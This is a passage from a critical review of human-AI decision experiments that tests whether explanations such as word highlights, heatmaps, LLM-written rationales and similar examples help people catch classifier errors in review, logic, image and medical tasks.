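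Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the original data and separated two ways people can lose accuracy. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong items. Only discrimination loss concerns error detection. The heatmap and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance loss, but people with the statement had less discrimination loss. This is surprising because the statement was the same for every review and could not show which predictions were wrong. Perhaps people who knew that the model was usually right disagreed with it only on the reviews they felt surest about.

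Guo and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal decision-maker would do by choosing between the AI's answer and a person's own answer on each review. It would do only marginally better than the AI alone. The participants had too little knowledge to add, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance with any explanation. Later studies avoid this problem by choosing tasks on which people and AI are about equally accurate.

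Overall scores can hide the same pattern in current work. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from a multimodal AI, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice when they saw explanations and 40.0% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

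### Showing which way the words point

Perhaps the heatmap failed to improve error detection because it didn't show whether each word suggested a fake or a genuine review. A reader who is told that a review is fake, but sees that several heavily weighted words suggest it is genuine, has a reason to doubt the label.

Lai, Liu and Tan tested coloured highlights on the same set of reviews, with green for words that suggest a genuine review and red for words that suggest a fake. All 480 participants first completed a short tutorial with guidelines and ten worked examples. With no help beyond the tutorial, people were right about 60% of the time. Highlights in a single colour did not significantly improve accuracy, while red and green highlights raised it to about 70%. Adding the predicted label did not significantly improve it further.

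Lai and colleagues see this as a good result because people reached the higher accuracy without seeing the model's prediction, and so kept more control over the decision. But a row of mostly red words nearly reveals the prediction. Participants could have counted colours and followed the majority, and with a model that is right 86% of the time, this would have raised their accuracy for the same reason as before. The experiment shows that direction matters a lot to whether highlights influence people, but leaves open whether it helps them catch the model's mistakes.

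Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why that might be difficult. All 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the words counted as signs of a fake or genuine review, and some made up reasons to help them remember. One resorted to memorising that "my husband" and "Chicago" are signs of a fake review. Knowing that a word has a large weight doesn't help you much in judging a prediction if you can't tell whether the weight makes sense for that review.

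### When the AI is wrong half the time

If exactly half of the predictions are wrong, as in the original labelling of the toxicity experiment, following more of them at random does not change accuracy, because it adds as many mistakes as correct answers. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used this design with 24 positive reviews from the same collection. The 302 participants judged each review alone, then saw the AI's label and could change their answer. One group saw no explanation, another saw LIME highlights, and a third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote for the label.

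The free-text explanations improved accuracy compared with both other groups, but the highlights did not improve it. Under ordinary conditions, the explanations also made people more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. This is surprising because the explanations had nothing to do with how the classifier worked. Haduong and Smith gave ChatGPT the label, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that label in fewer than 50 words. ChatGPT may have given weaker reasons for wrong labels, which readers could then check against the review. When LIME highlighted the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review, readers had no comparable reason to check.

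The finding is fragile, though. Haduong and Smith describe the gain in accuracy as marginal, and the benefits for reliance disappeared when participants stood to lose money for wrong answers or had only 30 seconds to earn a bonus. In one of their statistical models, explanations are associated with a lower chance of resisting wrong advice, which is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison between groups.

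### What people prefer

Modern language models can classify a review and fluently explain the label, and people clearly like these explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues compared such explanations with word highlighting in a study they ran in 2025. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. The interviewees distrusted excessive detail, contradictions and pushy recommendations, and trusted reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. The researchers included these cues in their instructions to ChatGPT 5.0, which labelled each review and gave a short list of reasons.

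The highlights came from a different classifier, through layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes a neural network's output score backwards through the layers until every word has a share of it. The highlighted reviews also lacked capital letters and punctuation, which probably made them harder to read.

The researchers showed 166 online shoppers three genuine and three fake product reviews, each with both a highlighting and a language-based explanation. Participants compared the two explanations on scales from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (language-based much better).

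| What participants compared | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Mental effort (positive = less effort for language-based) | 0.83 |

The preference is strong and consistent, but the six findings are not really separate. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and help with the decision at 0.96, so participants were probably expressing one general opinion several times. Only the mental effort rating varied somewhat independently.

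In comments explaining their opinions, many participants called the highlighting arbitrary or confusing because it marked words without giving a reason. One asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining its relevance, which is nearly what the interviewees had wanted in 2020. A few liked highlights because they were quick to take in. Others found the language-based explanations wordy and repetitive, and several suggested combining a short text with a few highlights.

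None of these results show whether the explanations helped participants judge the reviews more accurately, because nobody recorded that. "Help with the decision" means that participants felt the explanation had helped them. They also had no chance to detect an error, because ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly. If it had called a genuine review fake and given four plausible reasons, the qualities that participants praised might well have made the mistake harder to notice. The researchers had instructed it to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but misleading explanations are a danger, and they call for tests of decision accuracy.

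One of their own examples shows how this could happen. A shopper looking for an e-book reads a garbled review of a story about a camping trip. ChatGPT correctly labels the review as fake, but its explanation is that the reviewer never mentions the Kindle's screen or battery life. That would be a fair point about an e-reader, but it is a bad reason to distrust a book review, since a genuine one wouldn't mention those features either.

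## Review sentiment and logic questions: evidence for one answer or for two

People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they are sometimes right when it is wrong. With the fake hotel reviews, they were seldom right when the AI was wrong, and anyone who accepted every label would have beaten all nine groups. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked at eight earlier studies of explanations, on tasks ranging from loan defaults to quiz questions. They found that explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but that in all eight the AI would have done better alone.

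Bansal and colleagues argued that explanations for decision-making should aim at complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If accuracy is the goal, there is little reason to put a person in charge of an AI that does better without one. To leave room for complementary performance in their experiment, they picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants.

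Even so, complementary performance is rarely observed (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024, *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*). *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a recent exception, in the review of requests for a court ruling against someone who has not answered a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than reviewers alone or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

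Bansal and colleagues used three tasks. In two of them, people decided whether reviews were mostly positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. In the third, people answered multiple-choice logic questions like those in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
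| People's accuracy alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| AI's mistakes | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Pay per correct answer | 5 cents | 5 cents | 30 cents |

Each condition had roughly 100 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. The AI was a version of RoBERTa trained for each task, a strong model at the time but now an old one. The researchers left out ambiguous reviews, so every item had a clear correct answer.

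The pay discouraged people from simply copying the AI. On the reviews, they earned an extra 50 cents for accuracy above 90% and a dollar for accuracy above 95%, while copying gave them only 84%. The LSAT bonuses were less well designed to discourage copying, because they started at 30%, 50% and 85%, and a person who copied every answer would have scored 65% and earned the second bonus.

Participants also learned after every item whether they had answered correctly, so they could find out how far to trust the AI. A moderator or a doctor often cannot find this out until much later, if at all.

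### One wrong recommendation under each condition

One of the book reviews opens with praise and ends badly. The AI called it positive with 62.7% confidence, which was wrong. This is an invented review of the same shape:

> I loved the heroine from the first page. By the end I was sorry I had bought the book.

All participants with AI help saw the recommendation and the confidence score. They differed in which words they saw highlighted.

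| Condition | Highlights in the invented review |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | None |
| Evidence for the predicted answer | "loved", in the colour of the "positive" button |
| Evidence for both answers | "loved" in that colour and "sorry" in the colour of the "negative" button |
| Adaptive | The same as evidence for both answers, because the AI's confidence is low |

If the explanation marks evidence for only the predicted answer, a hurried reader could stop after the first sentence and agree with the AI. Marking "sorry" as well makes the ending harder to miss. The explanation is then longer but not more comprehensive, because the second colour marks evidence against the prediction.

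Bansal and colleagues based the adaptive version on a pilot study with 50 people per condition. In the pilot, showing evidence for the predicted answer slightly raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Showing evidence for both answers weakened this effect. To keep the gain while reducing the loss, they tried adding evidence for the second answer only when the AI was unsure.

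They first adjusted the AI's confidence scores to match how often it was actually right, then set the threshold at the median, about 89% for both kinds of review. This separated the mistakes well, with the AI misclassifying 7 of the 25 reviews below the threshold and 1 of the 25 above it.

In most of the review conditions, the highlighted words were selected using LIME. In another adaptive condition, a member of the research team picked a short, convincing passage for each side. This was meant to show what better explanations could achieve.

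Highlights are of little use for a logic question, so the LSAT explanations were written arguments of at most two sentences. The arguments for correct answers came from a test preparation book. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for incorrect answers, matching the book's tone and brevity so that participants couldn't rely on clumsy writing to spot a wrong recommendation.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

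The AI improved people's accuracy in all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. The AI alone scored 84%. The same kind of help raised accuracy by a relative 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on LSAT questions. Every group that worked with the AI achieved complementary performance, meaning it was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

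The explanations did not detectably add to this. For each comparison of accuracy, the table gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions were equally good. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant.

| Comparison | Beer | Books | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for predicted answer vs confidence only | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
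| Evidence for both answers vs predicted answer | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive vs confidence only | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Expert-written vs AI-generated, both adaptive | 0.19 | 0.43 | – |

These experiments were precise enough to rule out a large effect, though a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that there was none. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the two review tasks and estimated that each kind of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The 95% intervals all lie between −3 and +2. The clearest effect was that evidence for both answers lowered accuracy on beer reviews by about 2 points, with an interval from −3 to −1.

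However, average accuracy is an insensitive measure of error detection here because only 8 of the 50 reviews were misclassified. If an explanation had helped everyone catch one more of the eight and nothing else had changed, average accuracy would have risen by only 2 percentage points.

The comparison group also had more help than the usual prediction-only condition, because it saw the AI's confidence score. Bansal and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a score is very easy to display and an explanation should improve on it. Some participants used the score to make their own adaptive rule. In a sample of 409 descriptions of how people had used the AI, 90 mentioned confidence, and about a quarter of those gave a cut-off below which they became wary. The cut-offs averaged between 83% and 90%, depending on the task, close to the researchers' own threshold.

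Expert-written explanations brought no significant gain over AI-generated ones, although people preferred them. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found the expert explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, and on book reviews the figures were 50% and 40%. The researchers compared the two sources only in the adaptive display, so an expert's choice of words might matter more in another display. But the expert had looked for convincing passages, and a convincing passage for the wrong answer does little to help someone catch a mistake. Bansal and colleagues reached the same conclusion and called for explanations that inform people rather than just persuade them.

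Guo, Ustun and Hullman offer a more general reason for the weak results. An explanation computed from the review and the prediction contains no new information for an ideal reader of both, so it can only help real readers who have missed something in the text. To find out how much people had missed, they estimated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with people's own answers, and then with the explanations added. The explanations added a fair amount for hotel reviews. Most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a beer without much help from highlighted words like "delicious", and the explanations added almost nothing for beer reviews. They also added almost nothing for book reviews, except when they gave evidence for the predicted answer.

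### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

Bansal and colleagues separated the AI's correct recommendations from its mistakes. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, evidence for the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, compared with the confidence score alone. The explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so the averages hide this effect.

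Evidence for both answers reduced this effect in both directions. On beer reviews, the adaptive version worked roughly as intended. People did better with it than with one-sided evidence when the AI was wrong, and better than with two-sided evidence when the AI was right. The differences were smaller on the other tasks and did not produce a significant overall improvement in any of them.

Later papers, such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tend to cite the study as showing that explanations make people accept right and wrong advice alike. The book reviews are an exception. When the AI was wrong, people were 5% more accurate with evidence for the predicted answer than with the confidence score. The difference is less than half a review per person, so it may not mean much, but accuracy did not fall as it did in the other two tasks.

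Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see. Most people working alone had classified these reviews correctly. Participants received feedback after every item, so they could see the AI fail on an obvious one and trust it less afterward. One wrote that they had tried to take its advice but "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". In the sample of descriptions, 30% of the book participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions.

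This is plausible, but it fits poorly with another of their observations, that the AI's errors overlapped more with people's errors on book reviews than on the other tasks. They use this overlap to explain why the AI helped so little on book reviews. It is hard to see how the AI's mistakes could be both unusually obvious and unusually similar to people's own. The effect of an explanation probably depends on which mistakes the AI happens to make, and seven or eight mistakes per task are too few to say much more.

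Of the people who had seen explanations and described their approach, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% (17 people) said they used them to judge whether the AI's reasoning made sense. More people (9%) said they used them to read faster, as Carton and colleagues suspected people did in the toxicity experiment.

### Why suspicion is not enough

On reviews where the AI's confidence was low, people who saw evidence for both answers agreed with it less often than people who saw evidence for only one. The evidence for a second answer made them more suspicious, as intended, but no more accurate overall.

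The AI classified 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews correctly. If evidence for the second answer made people reject an extra tenth of these recommendations at random, they would lose 1.8 correct answers on average and gain only 0.7. Rejecting more recommendations helps only if people mainly reject the wrong ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the same trade-off in its summary of this and later research, where explanations that contrast two answers reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

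On LSAT questions, a person who correctly rejects the AI's answer must still choose among three others, and a random guess will be right only a third of the time. Someone who couldn't solve the question alone may still be unable to solve it after learning to distrust the AI's answer.

Guo and colleagues (2024) also applied their method, which separates reliance loss from discrimination loss, to the LSAT data. Participants followed the AI somewhat more often than they should have, but nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have made very little difference, because people needed help telling which questions to follow it on.

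*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the 2021 study, argues that an explanation is useful only if it lets people verify the answer, and that most tasks make this hard whatever the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree. They point out that information that doesn't verify the answer, such as a statement of the AI's overall accuracy, can still help people use what they already know. The hotel-review experiment supports their view, since the accuracy statement did at least as well as the heatmap.

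In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5-mini from 2025, and questions from several areas, including general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

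Most of the gain came from accepting correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The comparison group had no AI help, so the experiment doesn't show what the second answer or the explanations contributed separately. But it gives little reason to think that a fluent modern model solves the problem Bansal and colleagues found.

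Adaptive explanations only work if low confidence is a sign of error. RoBERTa's confidence was a good indicator of error in the 2021 study, where seven of the eight mistakes on each kind of review fell below the confidence threshold. GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception tasks it distinguished them no better than chance. An adaptive system that relied on such a score would often add evidence for a second answer where nobody needed it and leave it out where the model was confidently wrong.

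Matching people with an AI of similar accuracy is getting harder too. Across all questions, GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than the majority vote of ordinary participants. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. Experts might have done better, but there is little room here for any explanation to produce complementary performance.

A system can also adapt its explanations to the user instead of the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people saw explanations supporting the AI's answer only when their trust was low. In those cases, underreliance fell by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and accuracy rose by 10% to 19%. Showing them every time was less useful, and in one task it increased underreliance among people with low trust. This is evidence that the timing of an explanation matters, but it mainly concerns people who reject good advice, not people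 who miss the AI's errors.

### Greying out irrelevant words

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) toned down the parts of an explanation that people would consider irrelevant, rather than adding a second side. They used film reviews and a classifier trained on only 200 examples so that it would make enough mistakes. It was right about 85% of the time on an ordinary sample, but half of its predictions in the experiments were wrong.

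The ordinary explanation highlighted the ten words to which LIME gave the most weight, in blue for positive and red for negative. These often included words such as "this" or "to", which are irrelevant to the quality of a film. For the selective explanation, the researchers collected examples of words that people considered relevant, then trained a second, simpler model on them to predict which highlighted words in a new review people would find irrelevant. The display turned those words grey instead of hiding them, so a reader could still see that the classifier had used them.

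In the first study, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews. One group saw ordinary explanations, and the other two saw selective ones based on their own criteria, which they had given beforehand either by writing down relevant words or by criticising the AI's highlights. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06), and the group that wrote down words did slightly worse than the rest. Both selective groups still found the AI more useful.

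The group that wrote down words produced rather poor criteria. People in it listed only about 11 different words on average, most of them positive, compared with 52 for those who criticised highlights. As a result, the display sometimes greyed out obviously relevant words like "best".

The 161 participants in the second study gave no criteria of their own. Instead, the selective explanations followed the majority opinion of the people who had criticised highlights in the first study. Half of the participants judged the same 20 reviews as before, and the other half judged randomly chosen reviews, on which selective explanations made a clear difference.

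| Randomly chosen reviews | Ordinary explanation | Selective explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong predictions accepted (overreliance) | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true answer, when the AI was wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |

The figures for correct predictions follow from the others, because exactly half of the predictions were wrong. People caught more errors and raised slightly fewer false alarms, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. As a result, *d′* rose from about 1.7 to 2.1. None of the highlights for toxic comments or hotel reviews had produced this kind of improvement.

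The last row suggests this happened because many of the words that misled the classifier were irrelevant. Greying them out left a larger share of coloured words pointing to the true answer, so the highlights gave less support to the wrong one.

Each group had only about 40 people, though, and on the original 20 reviews the selective explanations again failed to help. People tended to do slightly worse with them. Lai and colleagues blame the choice of reviews, because two of the 20 accounted for a large share of people's mistakes in the first study. The random reviews are the better test because they cover many more cases, but the study needs repeating because the benefit disappeared with a different sample. Everyone also saw some kind of explanation, so selective explanations may be better than ordinary ones but no better than a prediction alone.

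Perceived usefulness did not follow accuracy. In the first study, perceived usefulness rose but accuracy did not. In the second, accuracy improved on the random reviews, while perceived usefulness stayed the same. Lai and colleagues think people in the first study valued having a say in what the AI displayed. These participants also found the task more demanding, presumably because of the extra work.

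These experiments change both the amount of information and its relevance, because a selective explanation has fewer coloured words as well as more relevant ones. People who wrote down their own words also saw fewer coloured words, but a poorer choice of them, and their results were weak. This hints that relevance matters more, but these people also had a different task beforehand and saw different reviews from the successful group, so relevance may not explain the difference. A direct test would need another group whose displays had the same number of words greyed out at random.

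## Image classifiers: heatmaps and similar examples

Readers can use a highlighted word's meaning to judge whether it should have influenced the prediction, but viewers of a photograph's heatmap have to work out what in the marked patches of pixels mattered to the classifier. Shen and Huang found that online workers given five heatmaps of each photograph did worse than those who saw the photograph alone.

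The 150 workers knew that the classifier had mislabelled every photograph, and had to guess which of five labels it had given. Three of the heatmaps came from a perturbation method that searches for the part of the picture that best preserves the prediction and blacks out the rest. These heatmaps kept 20%, 40% and 50% of the picture, ranging from a fairly minimal explanation to a fuller one. The fourth came from Grad-CAM, a gradient method that marks the broad regions that most raised the score for the predicted label. The fifth came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several slightly noisy copies of the picture.

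In the first experiment, workers guessed the label correctly 81% of the time without heatmaps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most of the workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. Accuracy fell from 73% without heatmaps to 63% with them.

Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by apparent cause. The last column shows the change for each cause multiplied by that cause's share of the photographs.

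| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object looks like something else | 112 | 84% | 66% | −10.1 points |
| Classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% | +1.1 points |
| Classifier named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% | +0.3 points |
| Background suggests another label | 18 | 59% | 41% | −1.6 points |
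| "Correct" label is doubtful | 6 | 77% | 67% | −0.3 points |

Nearly all of the drop comes from objects that look like something else. These were easy without help because the four other options were random, so the worker only had to pick the one that resembled the object. Maps that black out at least half of the picture may have distracted people from the resemblance. The result for backgrounds is more disappointing, though it rests on only 18 photographs, because a heatmap should reveal the mistake when a classifier predicts a shower curtain that isn't there based on the rest of the bathroom.

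Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may capture too little of the classifier's behaviour, that people may not notice the differences that matter, or that the methods may work badly on the pictures the classifier gets wrong. They also acknowledge that five maps on one page may have interfered with each other. No group saw only one map, so we can't tell whether fewer maps would have done less harm.

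Guessing which wrong label a classifier gave is also a different task from detecting that the label is wrong. One photograph showed a restaurant with a dome, which the classifier may have confused with a rickshaw's canopy. Someone who would never have guessed "rickshaw" could still immediately see that it was wrong.

Alqaraawi and colleagues varied the amount of information people saw. Their 64 participants looked at 12 example photographs with the classifier's results, then predicted whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. With the examples, a quarter of the participants also saw heatmaps, a quarter saw the classifier's ten highest scores for each photograph, a quarter saw both, and a quarter saw neither. Heatmaps raised the participants' accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%. The scores had no significant effect, whether or not people also saw heatmaps.

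Participants in all groups were poor at predicting failures. Their predictions were correct for 79% of the photographs that the classifier got right, but for fewer than half of those it got wrong. Heatmaps also changed what participants looked for. Features with a definite location, such as ears or legs, made up 84% of the features mentioned by people with heatmaps, compared with 55% for people without them. A heatmap cannot mark poor lighting or low contrast, though either may be the reason the classifier failed.

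### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. About half of the participants judged images of everyday things from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the rest judged images of dog breeds. The classifier, ResNet-34, was modest even for 2021, with 73% accuracy on ImageNet.

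A third of the labels were correct and a third were ordinary mistakes. For the final third, the researchers had made the classifier fail by altering the pixels so slightly that people would hardly notice.

| Participants saw the label, the confidence score and | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
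| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images with the predicted label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. All five dog groups scored lower.

On ImageNet, people who saw similar examples did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM or the object map. The three kinds of map did not differ significantly, so the object map, which had nothing to do with the classifier, was about as useful as a real heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues point out that heatmaps often cover only the main object, whether the label is right or wrong. Similar examples let people compare the photograph with other images of the predicted class. For instance, when the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the example lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird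 in the photograph lacked.

Comparing an image with similar examples requires the ability to see the relevant difference. With dogs, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and most people couldn't tell the two apart. People were significantly less accurate when shown similar examples or perturbation heatmaps than when shown only the confidence score.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurately people would judge the classifier's labels on unaltered photographs with the usual share of errors. On ImageNet, accuracy was 84.8% with the confidence score and as high as 88.8% with heatmaps. A rule that accepts every label above a set confidence scored 80.8%, so people's judgment improved on the rule. But people with heatmaps or examples from the classifier tended to accept more labels, so, as with the hotel reviews, the four-point gain over the confidence score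 isn't evidence that they caught more errors.

Everyone in the study, including the confidence-only group, also saw a definition of the label and three typical training images before each question. The similar examples in the table were three additional pictures, chosen for their closeness to the photograph.

### When similar examples excuse a mistake

The closest training images can also make a wrong label look more reasonable. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments with 349 people and a classifier of handwritten digits. When the classifier read a 6 as a 0, for instance, the explanation showed three zeros from its training data that looked rather like sixes. The comparison group saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so both groups saw the same number of examples and only the relevance of the examples differed.

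Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each classification was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the first experiment, they rated wrong classifications 1.82 on average when shown similar examples and 1.62 when shown unrelated ones. In the second, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Both differences were statistically significant, but ratings of correct classifications hardly changed.

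These shifts were small and at the bottom of the scale, so people still thought the classifications were wrong. This is unsurprising, since they had been reading digits since childhood. The examples made the errors seem more excusable, but there is little evidence that they stopped people from noticing the errors.

The first experiment also varied how often the classifier was wrong. The average rating of an error was 1.23 when 3% of the classifications were wrong, 1.93 at 30% and 1.99 at 60%. The effect of the examples did not differ significantly between these rates, nor between rates of 4%, 12%, 20% and 28% in the second experiment. But the first experiment had fewer than 30 people for each combination, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

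People became more lenient as errors became more common, which seems odd. Part of the reason may be that 3% of 30 items is a single error, so the lowest rating depends heavily on which error the researchers picked. But trust in the system as a whole fell as errors increased, and the examples did not restore it.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script, each with three similar training images. Excluding undecided ratings, people recognised 77% of the errors on ordinary digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. They still accepted 90% of the correct Kannada classifications. The study shows that examples are not enough for people who don't know the script, but it can't show whether examples help or hurt because it had no group without them.

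The choice of examples matters. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) gave 98 people three examples for each Kannada digit and varied only the method for choosing them. The usual method picks the images in the predicted class that are closest to the digit being classified. When the prediction is wrong, it finds atypical members of the wrong class that resemble the digit. The new method picks typical members of the predicted class, which makes a mismatch easier to see.

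People who saw typical examples rated wrong classifications 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for those who saw the closest examples. The two groups rated correct classifications almost identically (4.33 and 4.35), so the typical-example group was not just more suspicious in general. That group also answered faster, in 12.9 seconds per item instead of 15.7, but did not find the explanations more helpful or trust the system more. As with the selective explanations for film reviews, there was no group without explanations.

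### Adding a box to the example

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, directly varied the amount of information people received. The 163 participants judged 24 misclassified ImageNet photographs, mixed with 8 correctly classified ones. Each wrong label came with one similar training image. For half of them, a box also marked the part of the photograph that most influenced the prediction, and a second box marked the matching part of the training image.

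To make the comparison fair, the researchers divided the errors into two sets of 12. One group saw boxes on the first set and the other group saw them on the second. The average rating with boxes was significantly higher for the second set (1.93) than for the first (1.77). This difference is weak evidence of the boxes' effect, because the sets contained different photographs and the second set got higher ratings in general.

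Kenny and colleagues found the more relevant result in an analysis they added afterwards. They separated out the photographs whose "wrong" label many people had found acceptable, three in the first set and four in the second. For the four in the second set, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

One of the ambiguous photographs shows a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier labelled "lemon". The box marks the lemon, and the training image shows another lemon with its pulp marked. From these, a viewer can see that the label refers to the decoration and may reasonably decide that it is fair. Kenny and colleagues regard this as better calibration, since the official label is only one of several possible answers. In a test of error detection, the same change of mind would count as overreliance.

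The study offers no good evidence that the extra detail helped or hurt people's judgement of plainly wrong labels. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and an ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The result also depends on four photographs that the researchers selected after seeing the ratings.

### X-rays and surgical images

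Medical staff know more about their images than most people know about dog breeds or Kannada. In 2021, Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands (*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 2025). Participants judged whether an X-ray was abnormal, then saw a heatmap, then saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

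| Participants had seen | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| X-ray and heatmap | 49.2% | 58.8% |
| X-ray, heatmap and diagnosis | 62.6% | 57.5% |

The heatmap didn't help when the AI was right, and people did slightly worse after seeing it when the AI was wrong. Then seeing the diagnosis helped a good deal when the AI was right and may have done a little more harm when it was wrong. Only the changes when the AI was right were statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, students' performance fell more than qualified radiographers', from 59.0% to 49.4% compared with 68.6% to 64.3%. Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so the study can't show whether people would have resisted a wrong diagnosis better without the heatmap.

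*Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison. In 2D/3D registration, software aligns an X-ray taken during surgery with a 3D scan so that the surgeon can navigate by the scan. An AI judged whether the alignment was accurate to within 2 millimetres, and participants decided whether to accept the alignment. The explanation was a Grad-CAM heatmap plus an indication of whether the AI was certain.

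People were right 55% of the time alone, 71% with the AI's judgement and 68% when they also saw the explanation. The AI alone was right 76% of the time. These are weighted figures, because the test contained equal numbers of four kinds of case: good and bad alignments that the AI had judged correctly, and good and bad ones that it had judged wrongly. Cho and colleagues multiplied the accuracy on each kind by how common it was in the full data:

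weighted accuracy = 0.226 × (good, AI right) + 0.534 × (bad, AI right) + 0.188 × (bad, AI wrong) + 0.051 × (good, AI wrong)

The study had five participants, all with an engineering background, who each judged 12 alignments in each condition. If the four kinds were evenly divided, the participants made 15 judgements per condition on bad alignments that the AI had recognised. One different answer among those 15 would change the weighted accuracy by 0.534 ÷ 15, or 3.6 percentage points. That is more than the difference between 71% and 68%, so the study gives no real evidence that explanations lowered accuracy. Participants often missed the AI's errors in both conditions, and they reported more trust when they saw explanations.

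### Can a heatmap reveal an error at a new hospital?

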